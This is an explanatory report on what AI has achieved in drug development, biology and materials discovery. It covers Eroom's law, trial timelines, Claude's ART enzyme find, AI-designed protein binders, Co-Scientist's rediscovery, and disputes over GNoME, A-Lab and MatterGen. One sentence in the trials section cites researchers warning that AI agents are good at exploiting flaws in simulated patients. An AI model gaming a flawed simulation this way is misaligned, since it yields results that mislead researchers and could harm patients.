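Even a perfect record in Phase I would not quite double the odds of success. Phase II has far more room for improvement, and it is where a wrong target usually shows. A 2026 article in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* reached a similar conclusion by modelling equal improvements at each stage. Shaywitz (2026), a co-author of the article and former drug-industry investor, summarises it in *AI in Drug R&D*, saying that better results around Phase II would help most, yet much of the AI work happens far earlier, where data are plentiful.

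The 13 per cent figure also holds only if the extra drugs passing Phase I are as good as the rest, and they may not be. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) reports that the industry's Phase I success rate fell from over 75 per cent in 2006–2008 to under 40 per cent in 2021–2023. The rate fell partly because companies now often use Phase I to look for early signs that a drug works, and drop it if they find none. A company can therefore have a high pass rate because it waits until Phase II to test whether its drugs work.

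Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, expects gains of about the size this arithmetic allows. He also sits on Anthropic's board, so he has a stake in both industries. He told the *Financial Times* that within a decade, AI could cut average development time from 12 years to eight, and that he hoped it would raise the share of drugs that succeed in human trials from 8 to 12 per cent. Novartis thinks AI could take up to two years off early discovery, which normally lasts about four, according to Flash.gr's *Η Novartis καταρρίπτει την αισιοδοξία της Anthropic*. The rest of the four-year cut would have to come mostly from later stages, so his forecast assumes that AI improves more than design.

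Both of Narasimhan's numbers amount to a gain of about one and a half times. That would be the industry's best news in decades, but well short of a century of progress in ten years. If the average development time falls to eight years only in 2036, a drug begun that year would reach patients around 2044.

### Eroom's law

Drug research has become less productive before, even as its tools improved. Between 1950 and 2010, scientists became vastly better at reading DNA, working out protein structures and screening compounds, yet the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) puts the total rise in cost per new drug at nearly 100-fold. Jack Scannell, a former investment analyst, and his colleagues named the trend Eroom's law in 2012. "Eroom" is "Moore" backwards,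 after Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

Scannell's group blamed the decline on four things. New drugs have to beat a growing stock of good, cheap old ones, a problem they called "better than the Beatles". Regulators became more cautious. Companies got used to solving problems with money. Researchers overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening would improve a drug's odds of working in people. Scannell says in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, an interview with Lubroth, that the decline stopped around 2010 but the trend has been flat since.

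Scannell now puts most weight on predictive validity, or how well a laboratory test or animal model predicts what a drug will do in patients. Nearly all the drugs that fail in people presumably worked in cells and mice first. He claims that improving the correlation between test results and patient outcomes by 0.1 can help as much as testing 100 times as many compounds.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose compounds' laboratory scores and their true benefits both follow bell curves, with correlation r, and a company picks the compound with the best score. The winner's expected benefit is r times its expected score, with both measured in standard deviations above the average. The best score is typically about 4.9 among a million compounds and about 5.7 among a hundred million. Testing a hundred times as many compounds therefore raises the winner's expected benefit by only about 17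 per cent, about as much as raising r from 0.5 to 0.59.

Some disease models differ greatly from the human disease. Rodents do not normally develop the amyloid plaques of Alzheimer's, so scientists alter their genes to make them do so. The two most widely used kinds of altered mouse reproduce only about 30 per cent of the protein changes in human patients, according to Insitro's review. An AI trained on data from such animals could become very good at finding treatments that work in mice but not in people. Scannell says that feeding AI with data from poor models "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second".

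He is still enthusiastic about companies that start with human data or realistic tests and then use AI to do more with them, because quality and quantity together are powerful. One obstacle is that a company that pays for a better model of a cancer gets little of the reward, because competitors can copy its target once it publishes early trial results.

### The optimists' reply

Amdahl's law assumes that the slow part of the job stays slow, but Amodei thinks it won't. His 2024 essay treats intelligence the way economists treat labour or land, as an input whose value depends on the others. For example, an air force that is short of planes gains little from more pilots. But Amodei thinks that over time, intelligence can also ease the shortages that limit it, by inventing better experiments and finding better targets.

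There is good evidence that better targets would help a lot. Some people are born with variants that change how a particular gene works, and their health gives a clue to what a drug acting on that gene would do. In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) examined more than 29,000 pairings of a drug target with a disease. Pairings supported by human genetics were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase I to the market as those without it. That would raise a base success rate of 8 per cent to about 21 per cent, a bigger gain than if every drug passed Phase I.

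Most of the opportunity is still unused. Only 4.8 per cent of the pairings in active trials had genetic support, and companies had tested only about 1.1 per cent of all genetically supported pairings in people. The advantage of genetic support grew with researchers' confidence about which gene a variant affects. Identifying that gene requires interpreting large datasets, which AI might do well.

The 2.6 figure has held up fairly well. Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues (2026), in *ct-validation*, reproduced it from the original data and got 2.9 with a curated public source. Pooling several trial registries reduced it to about 1.5, but 36 per cent of pairings counted as successes in the pooled data, against 14 per cent in the original, and a higher overall success rate automatically shrinks the ratio.

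A bigger worry is that most of the genetic evidence turned up after companies had already chosen their targets, so the figure does not directly show what happens when they use genetics to choose. A genetic link is also usually not enough to produce a drug. Before 2020, large genetic surveys had linked 217 genes to type 2 diabetes, and only one was the target of a marketed drug on that evidence alone.

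Larger datasets may help with diseases that genetics explains poorly. Xaira Therapeutics, an AI drug company, has measured how switching off genes changes 25.6 million cells of 16 kinds. But Insitro estimates that testing every single-gene change in every human cell type would take about ten million different experiments, roughly a thousand times as many as exist now. And Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* points out that much of what scientists need to know about diseases of old age accumulates only as fast as people age.

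### Can AI shorten the trials?

More effective drugs would need smaller trials. As a rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16/d² patients in each group, where d is the drug's effect in standard deviations. Doubling the effect from 0.2 to 0.4 therefore cuts the number of patients per group from 400 to 100. Needing fewer patients would help because finding them is one of the slowest parts of a trial. Recruitment took about 18 months on average in 2016–2019, up from 13 months in 2008–2011.

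AI can also help run trials by finding suitable patients in medical records, choosing hospitals and cleaning data. AstraZeneca has a deal with the software company Oracle to streamline recruitment. Vendors often promise to cut trial times by 30 to 50 per cent, but Insitro argues that this applies mainly to administration. It divides the 108 months between choosing a candidate and launching a drug into 54 months of treating and observing patients, 26 of trial administration, 16 of regulatory review and 12 of preparation for the first human trial. It estimates that AI could realistically remove 12 to 18 months, or 11 to 17 per cent. Even if AI eliminated all the administration and preparation, 70 months of treatment, observation and regulatory review would remain.

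There is little evidence that AI has already shortened trials, and it comes from the companies themselves. Sanofi says AI helped it skip a dose-selection study for its asthma drug lunsekimig, saving at least a year. That is a large saving, but it is for one drug, and later trials will have to show whether the chosen dose works.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that if AI leads to treatments for ever narrower groups of patients, trials could become a new bottleneck because each will have fewer people to recruit from. They work at Google DeepMind, so the warning doesn't come from a rival industry. They also doubt that simulated patients can replace real ones, because simulations are often crude and AI agents are good at exploiting their flaws.

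The biggest time savings would depend on regulators changing what they ask for. Narasimhan thinks development could speed up enormously if regulators required less testing because they were convinced that companies could predict a drug's behaviour in people with high confidence. A more modest change would be for regulators to accept an early biological sign, such as a change in a blood protein, instead of waiting years to see whether patients live longer. Shaywitz, who worked on such measures at the drugmaker Merck, says it takes a great deal of evidence to persuade even a company to rely on one, and far more to persuade a regulator. Researchers have to show that the early sign predicts the later outcome, which usually takes trials long enough to observe both.

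## What have general-purpose models discovered in biology?

General-purpose models have identified an unusual set of genes in viruses, designed small proteins that stick to chosen targets, and proposed drugs that worked on human cells in a dish. None of this has reached a human trial. The best results come from laboratory tests, and some are still predictions. They matter because drug development needs better targets, and a model that reads the literature and analyses data might supply them.

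### An odd pattern in virus DNA

The enzyme system that Anthropic announced in September 2026 comes closest to a discovery of new biology. Many genetic engineering tools began as oddities found in nature. For example, bacteria use restriction enzymes to cut up the DNA of invading viruses, and scientists adapted these enzymes to splice genes from one organism into another. Anthropic set up a research group in the spring of 2026 to look for more such oddities, according to the company's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026).

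New kinds of biological systems are hard to find in large numbers. DNA databases double about every four years, and the usual software searches them for relatives of known systems and sorts the results by features chosen in advance, so it misses anything unusual in a way nobody anticipated. A human expert might notice such a system but cannot read billions of sequences. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues tested whether Claude could do the expert's part of this search.

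*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Claude searched a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent planned and ran each task while a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks of their own. After the initial request, the agents worked without human input, scoring 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filing 19 reports for people to read.

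The interesting discovery came from a side path, when an agent reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before reporting the find, the agent worked out how many repeats there were, checked whether they matched any known system and looked for earlier papers about them. The team named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene, and a row of 3 to 21 copies of a sequence about 200 DNA letters long. The row resembles the one in CRISPR, but ART has none of CRISPR's cas genes.

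Anthropic's scientists then confirmed in the laboratory that the row produces separate short RNAs. In published data from a virus that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, these RNAs made up as much as 8 per cent of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection, which suggests that they do something useful. But the team has not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs, so any use in gene editing is still a prediction.

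Dario Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic suspected it had found a new gene-editing mechanism, and shares in gene-editing companies fell. Outside scientists were more reserved, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, found the results very interesting but pointed out that they do not demonstrate gene editing. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, called the work "genuinely intriguing" in Anthropic's own release.

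The finding's novelty is also disputed. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points out that a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* had already described a reverse transcriptase in a giant virus called MarsHill, along with the stretch of DNA beside it that codes for no protein. Claude's contribution was to notice that such a stretch contained repeats, connect it to the partner gene and propose that the three parts form a family.

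Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had just finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research described essentially the same thing. He had shared drafts of his dissertation with Claude through a private account. Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of taking his work and says he cannot show that it did. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests. Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment.

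Yoon and colleagues traced the behaviour to signals inside Claude that respond to repeated DNA, which supports the view that the agent detected the pattern in the sequence. This does not rule out that something in training made the model more likely to look there. Two groups often reach the same result independently, and if that happened here, Mestre's work makes it more likely that ART is real but weakens Claude's claim to priority.

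People chose the family of enzymes to study, which was already a good scientific decision because that family has often yielded useful tools. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, notes that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. One of them, Peter Yoon, used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared the Nobel Prize for CRISPR.

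### Designing proteins

Anthropic's other biology result is less surprising but much better tested. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had designed small binders, which are proteins that attach to a target, from scratch for 14 out of 15 target proteins. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes the work in enough detail for readers to follow what the agent did.

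1. **Reading.** Claude received a prompt of about 30,000 tokens (word fragments), access to the internet and a collection of papers on protein design.

2. **Proposing.** It chose where on the surface of each target a new protein should attach.

3. **Calling specialised models.** It ran publicly available models that protein engineers already use. Some generate a three-dimensional structure, others find a sequence of amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) that should fold into it, and others predict the shape of the new protein and its target together.

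4. **Ranking.** It put the designs through several rounds of improvement. It then picked 30 for each target, favouring those that cells could probably make, that would stay dissolved and that did not copy known binders.

5. **Sending designs to a laboratory.** Anthropic's staff placed the order, and two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins.

6. **Reading the results back.** People did this. The experiment went round the loop once, so Claude did not use the measurements to design a second, better batch.

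A separate test suggests how an agent might handle the last step. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 a contract laboratory's raw instrument files for a chemical sample. In about 20 minutes it calculated a purity of 96.4 per cent, compared with the laboratory's 96.33. It also suggested a follow-up check that the laboratory had run, and caught an error in its own first reading of the result. An agent may save little labour, because the laboratory's records show about two minutes of hands-on processing for one of the two measurements. But it could shorten the wait considerably, since the laboratory's finished report took four days to arrive.

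In the protein experiment, 354 of the 1,320 designs stuck to their targets. The share varied with the model and the set-up.

| Model and set-up | Limit on computing | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, all targets in one 48-hour session | 12,500 GPU-hours in total | 22.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, all targets in one 48-hour session | 12,500 GPU-hours in total | 26.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, a separate 24-hour session per target | 2,500 GPU-hours per target | 35.1% |

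Anthropic puts the typical hit rate today at 10 to 15 per cent. That figure comes from a public collection of designs against a different mix of targets, and some targets are much easier than others, so the comparison is rough. RBX1, a protein for which Adaptyv had run an open competition, allows a fairer one. Mythos Preview's hit rate there was 40 per cent, against 3.7 per cent for the human entrants, and its best design beat the winner. The table also makes the one-target-at-a-time method look slightly better than it is, because 15 targets at 2,500 hours each is three times the computing allowance of the other two runs.

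None of 90 designs for maltose-binding protein, which has a smooth surface with few places to attach, was confirmed to bind. Mythos Preview also failed on TNFα, the inflammatory protein that the arthritis drug Humira blocks. The generally weaker Opus 4.8 succeeded on TNFα, and Anthropic does not know why.

Scientists have studied most of these targets for years, so earlier papers showing where other binders attach could have helped Claude. But two targets came from Adaptyv's most recent competitions, chosen so that Claude could not draw on recorded successes, and it produced binders for both. The binders were new proteins designed with existing methods.

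Much of the credit belongs to the specialised models, which generated the shapes and sequences. Claude replaced the specialist who spends days or weeks running them. OpenAI's later *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* goes further, reporting that GPT-6 models can design protein structures and sequences using only reasoning and ordinary computer code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to five targets. Specialised models still helped to supply sequences and choose which candidates to test, and GPT-6 models remained weak at predicting a complete protein's structure.

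Anthropic acknowledges that tight binding is only the first step towards a medicine, and that drugmakers do not normally use proteins of this kind as drugs.

### A clue about brain disease

OpenAI's best-known biology result is about the earlier question of what goes wrong in a disease. It began with an experiment in which the company PerturbAI used CRISPR to knock out 1,947 disease-associated genes in the brain cells of 74 mice and measured gene activity in more than 7.7 million cells, according to Orelli (2026), in *PerturbAI emerges from stealth with an atlas full of data*. The experiment produced far more results than a team could easily interpret.

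In October 2026 OpenAI, PerturbAI and Scripps Research reported that thousands of AI agents had analyzed data from a mouse experiment. Each agent took one gene, looked at how disrupting it affected different brain cells, and searched the literature for an explanation. The researchers then combined the agents' reports into a searchable collection. The analysis took 32 minutes, and the team estimates that people would have needed between several months and a year, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 联合研究机构部署数千个 AI 智能体* (2026). The 32 minutes do not include the mouse experiment that produced the data.

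Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease* describes the most discussed lead, which concerns DCTN1, a gene linked to a rare disease that resembles Parkinson's. When the gene was disrupted, some cells became more active in making cholesterol. An agent connected this with earlier papers on faulty cholesterol transport and generated the hypothesis that a broken DCTN1 may misplace cholesterol inside nerve cells and so help to kill them. The observation comes from real cells, but nobody has tested the explanation. The hypothesis also partly combines existing ideas, since earlier research had already linked cholesterol transport to nerve disease.

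In a blind comparison of 20 pairs of reports, biologists preferred the one produced by many agents in 75 per cent of their judgements and the one produced by a single agent in 16.7 per cent, with the rest tied. This is good evidence that dividing the work produces more useful reports, but little evidence that their explanations are true, because a plausible, well-referenced report can still be wrong.

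This is also not purely a general-purpose result, because the agents ran on GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* explains that the model combines the coding and tool-using abilities of GPT-5.5 with extra strength in biology. OpenAI restricts it to approved organisations.

Gustavo Sudre, who works on AI and brain imaging at King's College London, sees a real shift in models that use their own judgement about what is interesting, but says that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge. He was commenting on Claude's enzyme, but his comment applies equally well to DCTN1.

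### Rediscovery or discovery?

Google's Co-Scientist runs several copies of Gemini that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. In 2024 the microbiologist José Penadés, of Imperial College London, asked it how a family of superbugs spreads resistance to antibiotics. His team had spent most of a decade on the problem and had not published the answer. Within two days Co-Scientist returned five explanations, and the top-ranked one matched his team's. It proposed that the genetic elements involved pick up tails from viruses and use them to enter new species of bacteria. Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), it did not.

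But much of the answer had already been published. Michael Le Page reported in *New Scientist* in 2025 that Penadés's group had published a paper in 2023 on how these elements take tails from viruses, and that Co-Scientist had access to it. The missing step was that the elements could use tails from viruses in other bacterial species. Penadés said that all the pieces had been published separately and the system put them together. That was useful, and his team had not done it quickly, but it was still a rediscovery because researchers already knew the answer and had the experiments to prove it.

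In the second well-known case, Co-Scientist found something its user didn't already know. Gary Peltz of Stanford University wanted existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. He chose two from his own reading, and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of his drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and promoted cell regeneration.

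These are laboratory results, but a drug that doctors already prescribe is easier to try in patients than a new one. Five drugs are too few to show that the model chooses better than Peltz. If two of the five work, a random split into groups of three and two would put both successes in the group of three 30 per cent of the time. Steven O'Reilly, of the British biotech company Alcyomics, also told *New Scientist* that the drugs were already well known to act against fibrosis.

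One way to test whether an AI system can predict a discovery rather than recall it is to give it only what was known before a certain date, then see whether it arrives at something people found later. Stanford researchers tried this with a "virtual biotech" of up to 37,000 agents, as reported in Business Today's *AI biotech without humans*. Using information from before January 2025, it proposed treating lung cancer with an antibody that carries a poison to cells with a protein called B7-H3. A drug company pursued the same strategy in August 2025, and its treatment won a special FDA designation for promising drugs. The Stanford team regards this as independent validation, but it is weak evidence because several companies were already testing this type of drug in patients before January 2025, including Daiichi Sankyo and Merck with ifinatamab deruxtecan.

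The virtual biotech's other finding may be more useful. Its agents catalogued roughly 50,000 clinical trials in less than a week. They found that drugs were 48 per cent more likely to reach the market when their target was concentrated in particular cell types and its gene tended to be either on or off, rather than active to varying degrees. That would raise the usual 8 per cent chance to about 12. Like the evidence on genetic targets, this finding comes from past trials, and nobody has yet chosen targets this way and measured the results.

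The results so far are one clear rediscovery, a set of new proteins made with known methods, two or three plausible new connections between published facts, and one natural system that may be new to science. Most of them fit Finkelstein's description of AI as very good at finding a needle in a haystack and less good at imaginative breakthroughs.

### Written help and bench skill

Skilled people did the laboratory work in all of these cases. The best evidence so far suggests that models are much less useful to people without those skills. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory and found that help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks.

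The likely reason is that much of laboratory work is hard to put into words. Google DeepMind calls this tacit knowledge, the skill a scientist builds over years of getting a cell line to grow. A model can explain a procedure correctly to someone who still cannot carry it out. A trial of this size could easily miss a modest benefit, so the lack of a significant difference does not rule one out. The models are also well over a year old, and the result may not hold for today's much stronger ones. But better text would help beginners only to the extent that they lack instructions.

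### The validation bottleneck

Google DeepMind describes the validation bottleneck using the philosopher Karl Popper's view that science advances by conjectures and refutations. It calls agents "conjecture machines", but refutation still requires physical experiments, which are slow and expensive. Google DeepMind divides research into having ideas, searching for the best version of an idea, and validating it. Agents now help a great deal with the first two. In mathematics a computer can often do the third as well, by checking a proof line by line, but in most other subjects Google DeepMind thinks the gap between producing ideas and validating them is growing.

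Claude designed its protein binders in a day or two, but the laboratory tests took weeks. Testing takes as long "whatever the software", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Some of the checking also comes before any experiment. Vivek Natarajan, a leader of the Co-Scientist project, warns that one invented claim on page 10 of a report can invalidate all of it, and it may take an expert to find the claim.

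Better ideas relieve the bottleneck because each test is more likely to succeed. At a hit rate of 12.5 per cent, the middle of the usual range, a laboratory has to test 23 designs for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one binder. At Mythos Preview's 35.1 per cent, it has to test 7. These figures assume that every design has the same independent chance of binding, which is optimistic because every design may fail against a hard target. More ideas of the same quality would not help a laboratory that was already testing as many designs as it could.

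The other remedy is to make testing faster. Google DeepMind, Ginkgo Bioworks and Lila Sciences are all investing in automated laboratories, where robots carry out experiments planned by software. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network of such facilities. Albergotti (2026), in *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, expects that models will eventually run experiments in these laboratories, analyse the results and plan the next round without human involvement. Anthropic's protein experiment did not complete this cycle. Trial and error could then make up for some of what biologists do not understand, since a system that can test thousands of options does not need a theory to predict which one will work.

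Nobody is close to that in most of biology. Google DeepMind says automated laboratories suit only some fields, cost a lot to build and are at an early stage. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, thinks robots are far from managing the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct. Binding tests are unusually easy to automate because the steps are the same every time. The lab makes a protein, puts it with its target and measures whether it sticks. Finding out what ART does, or whether DCTN1 misplaces cholesterol in nerve cells, requires new experiments, each designed in light of the last result.

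Automation also increases the number of experiments more than it shortens each one. Many human cell lines take about a day to divide, so an experiment that needs ten rounds of division takes about ten days, even if a robot runs a thousand copies in parallel.

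## Has AI found better materials for batteries, solar cells and carbon capture?

The best-known AI systems for finding materials have proposed hundreds of thousands of new crystals, but they have not yet led to a better battery, solar cell or carbon filter. Laboratories have made only a small share of these crystals, and some of the celebrated successes turned out to be compounds that were already known. One group has tested AI-designed electrolytes, the mixtures that carry charge inside a battery, and the best matched the top existing ones but did not beat them.

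### How the search works

Most of these systems look for stable crystals. A crystal is a pattern of atoms that repeats in three dimensions, and it is stable if rearranging its atoms into other substances would not lower their energy. Iron rusts because rust has less energy than separate iron and oxygen.

The search has three steps.

1. **Propose a crystal.** The simplest way is to take a known crystal and swap some of its elements for similar ones. A generative model can instead build a new arrangement from scratch.

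2. **Estimate its energy.** Density functional theory (DFT), a standard approximation to the quantum mechanics of electrons, does this fairly accurately but slowly. A neural network trained on earlier DFT results therefore sifts the candidates first, and DFT checks the most promising.

3. **Compare it with its rivals.** The computer works out whether the same atoms would have less energy as a mixture of other known substances.

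The third step uses a construction called the convex hull. Take two elements, A and B, and plot every known compound of the two on a graph. The horizontal position, x, is the share of atoms that are B. The vertical position, E, is the energy per atom compared with the pure elements. Now stretch a string tightly underneath all the points. The height of the string, C(x), is the lowest energy that any mixture of known substances can reach at that composition. A crystal's distance from it is:

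energy above the hull = E − C(x)

Suppose the elements A and B have one known compound, AB, with an energy of −1.0 electronvolts (eV) per atom. A model proposes a new compound, A₃B, at −0.55 eV per atom. The four atoms in A₃B could instead form two atoms of pure A, at zero, and one unit of AB, for an average of −0.5 eV per atom. The new compound is 0.05 eV lower, so the model predicts it is stable, and it becomes a new point on the hull. At −0.45 eV, it would have been 0.05 eV above the hull and would tend to break up into A and AB.

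Then somebody proposes A₂B, at −0.8 eV per atom. The four atoms of A₃B can now split into one atom of A and one unit of A₂B, which average −0.6 eV per atom. The energy of A₃B has not changed, but the compound is now 0.05 eV per atom above the hull. "Predicted stable" therefore means stable relative to the competing materials calculated so far.

Stability is also neither necessary nor sufficient for making a material. Diamond is slightly above the hull because graphite has lower energy, yet diamonds last. And a crystal on the hull may have no practical recipe, because the ingredients can form another compound along the way and react no further.

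### GNoME

Google DeepMind's GNoME, a specialised scientific model, ran this search on more than a billion candidates, mostly made by altering known crystals (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023, *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*). The network chose the most promising candidates, DFT checked them, and the results trained the network for the next round. After six rounds, more than 80 per cent of the structures it chose passed the DFT check, up from under 6 per cent at the start.

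This produced 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with earlier databases, the number reported in headlines. But many of them competed with one another, as A₃B did with A₂B, and only 381,000 were on the hull after the team updated it. That is still about eight times the 48,000 stable crystals found by earlier experiments and calculations. The 381,000 include 528 possible lithium-ion conductors, which might suit solid-state batteries.

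Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science work, says GNoME delivered the equivalent of 800 years of scientific progress in a day (Kohli, 2026, *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*). The comparison implies that scientists normally find about 475 stable materials a year, and it equates predicting a material with discovering one. Kohli adds that people still have to make and test the candidates.

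The best evidence for GNoME is that independent experimenters had already made 736 of the structures it predicted. This shows that the method finds real crystals, but not what share of the rest anyone could make.

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), two experienced materials chemists, called the work an exciting advance but found "scant evidence" of compounds on the list that were new, credible and useful. They picked ten entries at random and found a known crystal with essentially the same structure for each one. Ten is a small sample, but if a quarter of the list had no close known relative, a random ten would include at least one such entry about 94 per cent of the time.

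Some entries are impractical because of the elements they contain. More than 18,000 include promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements that exist only in tiny amounts. A ton of uranium, for example, yields less than a milligram of actinium. About 23,500 more contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together these entries make up about 11 per cent of the list.

The most common problem is disorder. Terbium and samarium, for example, are so alike that they occupy each other's positions at random in a real crystal. DFT calculations assume a temperature of absolute zero and a small repeating block of atoms, so they assign each element a fixed position. The result looks like a new ordered compound, but anyone who tried to make it would probably get a blend of a kind chemists already know.

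### The robot laboratory

The same problem undermined the other big claim of 2023. A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, uses robots to mix powders, heat them and X-ray the products. Software then identifies what formed and adjusts the recipe if the attempt failed. In a paper now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) originally reported making 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

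A few months later, in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined the X-ray data for 43 products, including some that had needed human help, and concluded that none was new. About two thirds were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds. The researchers blamed the software that matches X-ray patterns to crystals, which they consider too unreliable to use unsupervised.

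In 2026 Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published an *Author Correction* in *Nature*. They removed one compound because it had been in the software's training data, which left 40 successes out of 57 targets. After a new analysis by hand, they confirmed 36 of the 40 and called the other four inconclusive. They also explained that "new" had meant new to their prediction platform, not necessarily to science, and changed "novel materials" in the title to "inorganic materials".

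The two sides still count differently, because the corrected figure of 36 includes partly disordered versions of a target, which Leeman's group would not accept as the predicted material. But the corrected paper no longer claims discoveries that are new to science, so little dispute remains about novelty. The paper does show that robots can plan and carry out this kind of chemistry for weeks with little help. Checking the products for novelty would also have been quick. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* reports that an automatic search found close matches among known crystals for all 43 within seconds.

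### MatterGen

Microsoft's MatterGen is a generative model that designs crystals with the same diffusion technique David Baker's team uses for proteins. Users can steer it towards a chosen property, such as magnetism or stiffness. *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, 2025) reports that MatterGen's crystals were more than twice as likely to be new and stable as those of earlier generative models.

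Their definition of "stable" is generous, since it includes anything up to 0.1 eV per atom above the hull. A₃B in the example above would count as stable throughout. Measured against the Materials Project, a large public database, 78 per cent of MatterGen's structures met this definition and 13 per cent were below the hull. Against a bigger collection of known and calculated crystals, 75 per cent met it but only 3 per cent were below the hull. A better sign is that MatterGen produced more than 2,000 crystals that people had already made but that were not in its training data.

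The team made one of MatterGen's proposed materials in the laboratory, an oxide of tantalum and chromium chosen for its resistance to compression. That resistance measured within 20 per cent of the target, which seemed to show that the method worked.

In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt (2026) showed that the only MatterGen proposal Zeni's group had made matched a disordered compound that chemists first reported in 1971. A version of that compound was in MatterGen's training data. The old compound is also slightly stiffer, at 181 gigapascals against 169 for the group's sample. Zeni's group had designed its novelty check to allow for disorder, but the check missed the match. This one case does not show that most of MatterGen's proposals are old, and Juelsholt found no other clear duplicates among the published ones apart from some iron oxides.

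### How often do the predictions come true?

*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, November 2026) gives a better idea of the general success rate. Physicists at the University of Florida chose 34 three-element compounds that the big public databases list as stable or nearly so, melted the ingredients together with an electric arc, and X-rayed the products. The databases rest mainly on DFT and the convex hull, so this is more a test of the method that GNoME and MatterGen share than of either model.

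| What formed | Number of targets |
|---|---|
| The predicted structure or a close variant | 8 |
| A blend in which elements share positions at random | 11 |
| A mixture of other substances | 11 |
| Something the team could not identify | 4 |

Three of the eight successes were already in the literature, and two more were close to earlier findings. That leaves three compounds that are new by a strict standard, or 9 per cent of the attempts.

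Disorder was again a major cause of failure, partly because heat favours randomness. If two elements share half of the positions in a crystal equally and at random, the disorder lowers the crystal's free energy by about 0.038 eV per atom at 1,000°C. Calculations at absolute zero leave out this effect, which is larger than the margin by which the databases placed most of these 34 compounds below the hull. The databases also differ on 14 of the 31 targets that appear in more than one, with each of the 14 below the hull in one database and above it in another.

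Some of the failures may be due to the method, because a compound that does not form in an arc furnace might form another way. The choice of compounds also matters a great deal. An earlier group kept to one well-understood chemical family, chose compounds with a large predicted margin, and made 15 of the 16 it tried. Another group tried 15 sulphides and selenides and made none of them.

The Florida team found three simple checks that would have helped: whether a target had a low predicted risk of disorder, whether it was below the hull in one particular database, and whether its crystal would stay stable under its own vibrations. Eleven of the 34 targets passed all three, and eight of those formed. None of the other 23 did. The team worked out these rules after seeing the results, so the rules will probably do less well on new compounds, but they are easy to apply and test.

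Even a low success rate could matter because GNoME's list is so long. If 9 per cent of its 381,000 crystals were new and makeable, that would be about 34,000 compounds, more than all the stable ones previously catalogued from experiments. But finding them is difficult because validation is a bottleneck. At the pace of its 17-day run, A-Lab would need about 310 years to try the whole list.

### Makeable is not the same as useful

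The three new Florida compounds all contain platinum, and one of them, TiPt₅Si, is about 93 per cent platinum by weight. The team was testing predictions, not looking for a product. But a material for batteries or power plants has to be cheap by the tonne, and energy above the hull is unrelated to price.

It is also unrelated to whether a material suits its intended use. A solar cell needs a material with the right band gap, the minimum energy of light that it can absorb, which is ideally around 1.3 or 1.4 eV for an ordinary cell. When Zeni's group tested whether MatterGen could hit a chosen band gap, it used a target of 3.0 eV. A material with that band gap would absorb only violet and ultraviolet light and let most sunshine through. The test showed that users can steer the model, which might be valuable for solar research later, but it was not a search for solar materials.

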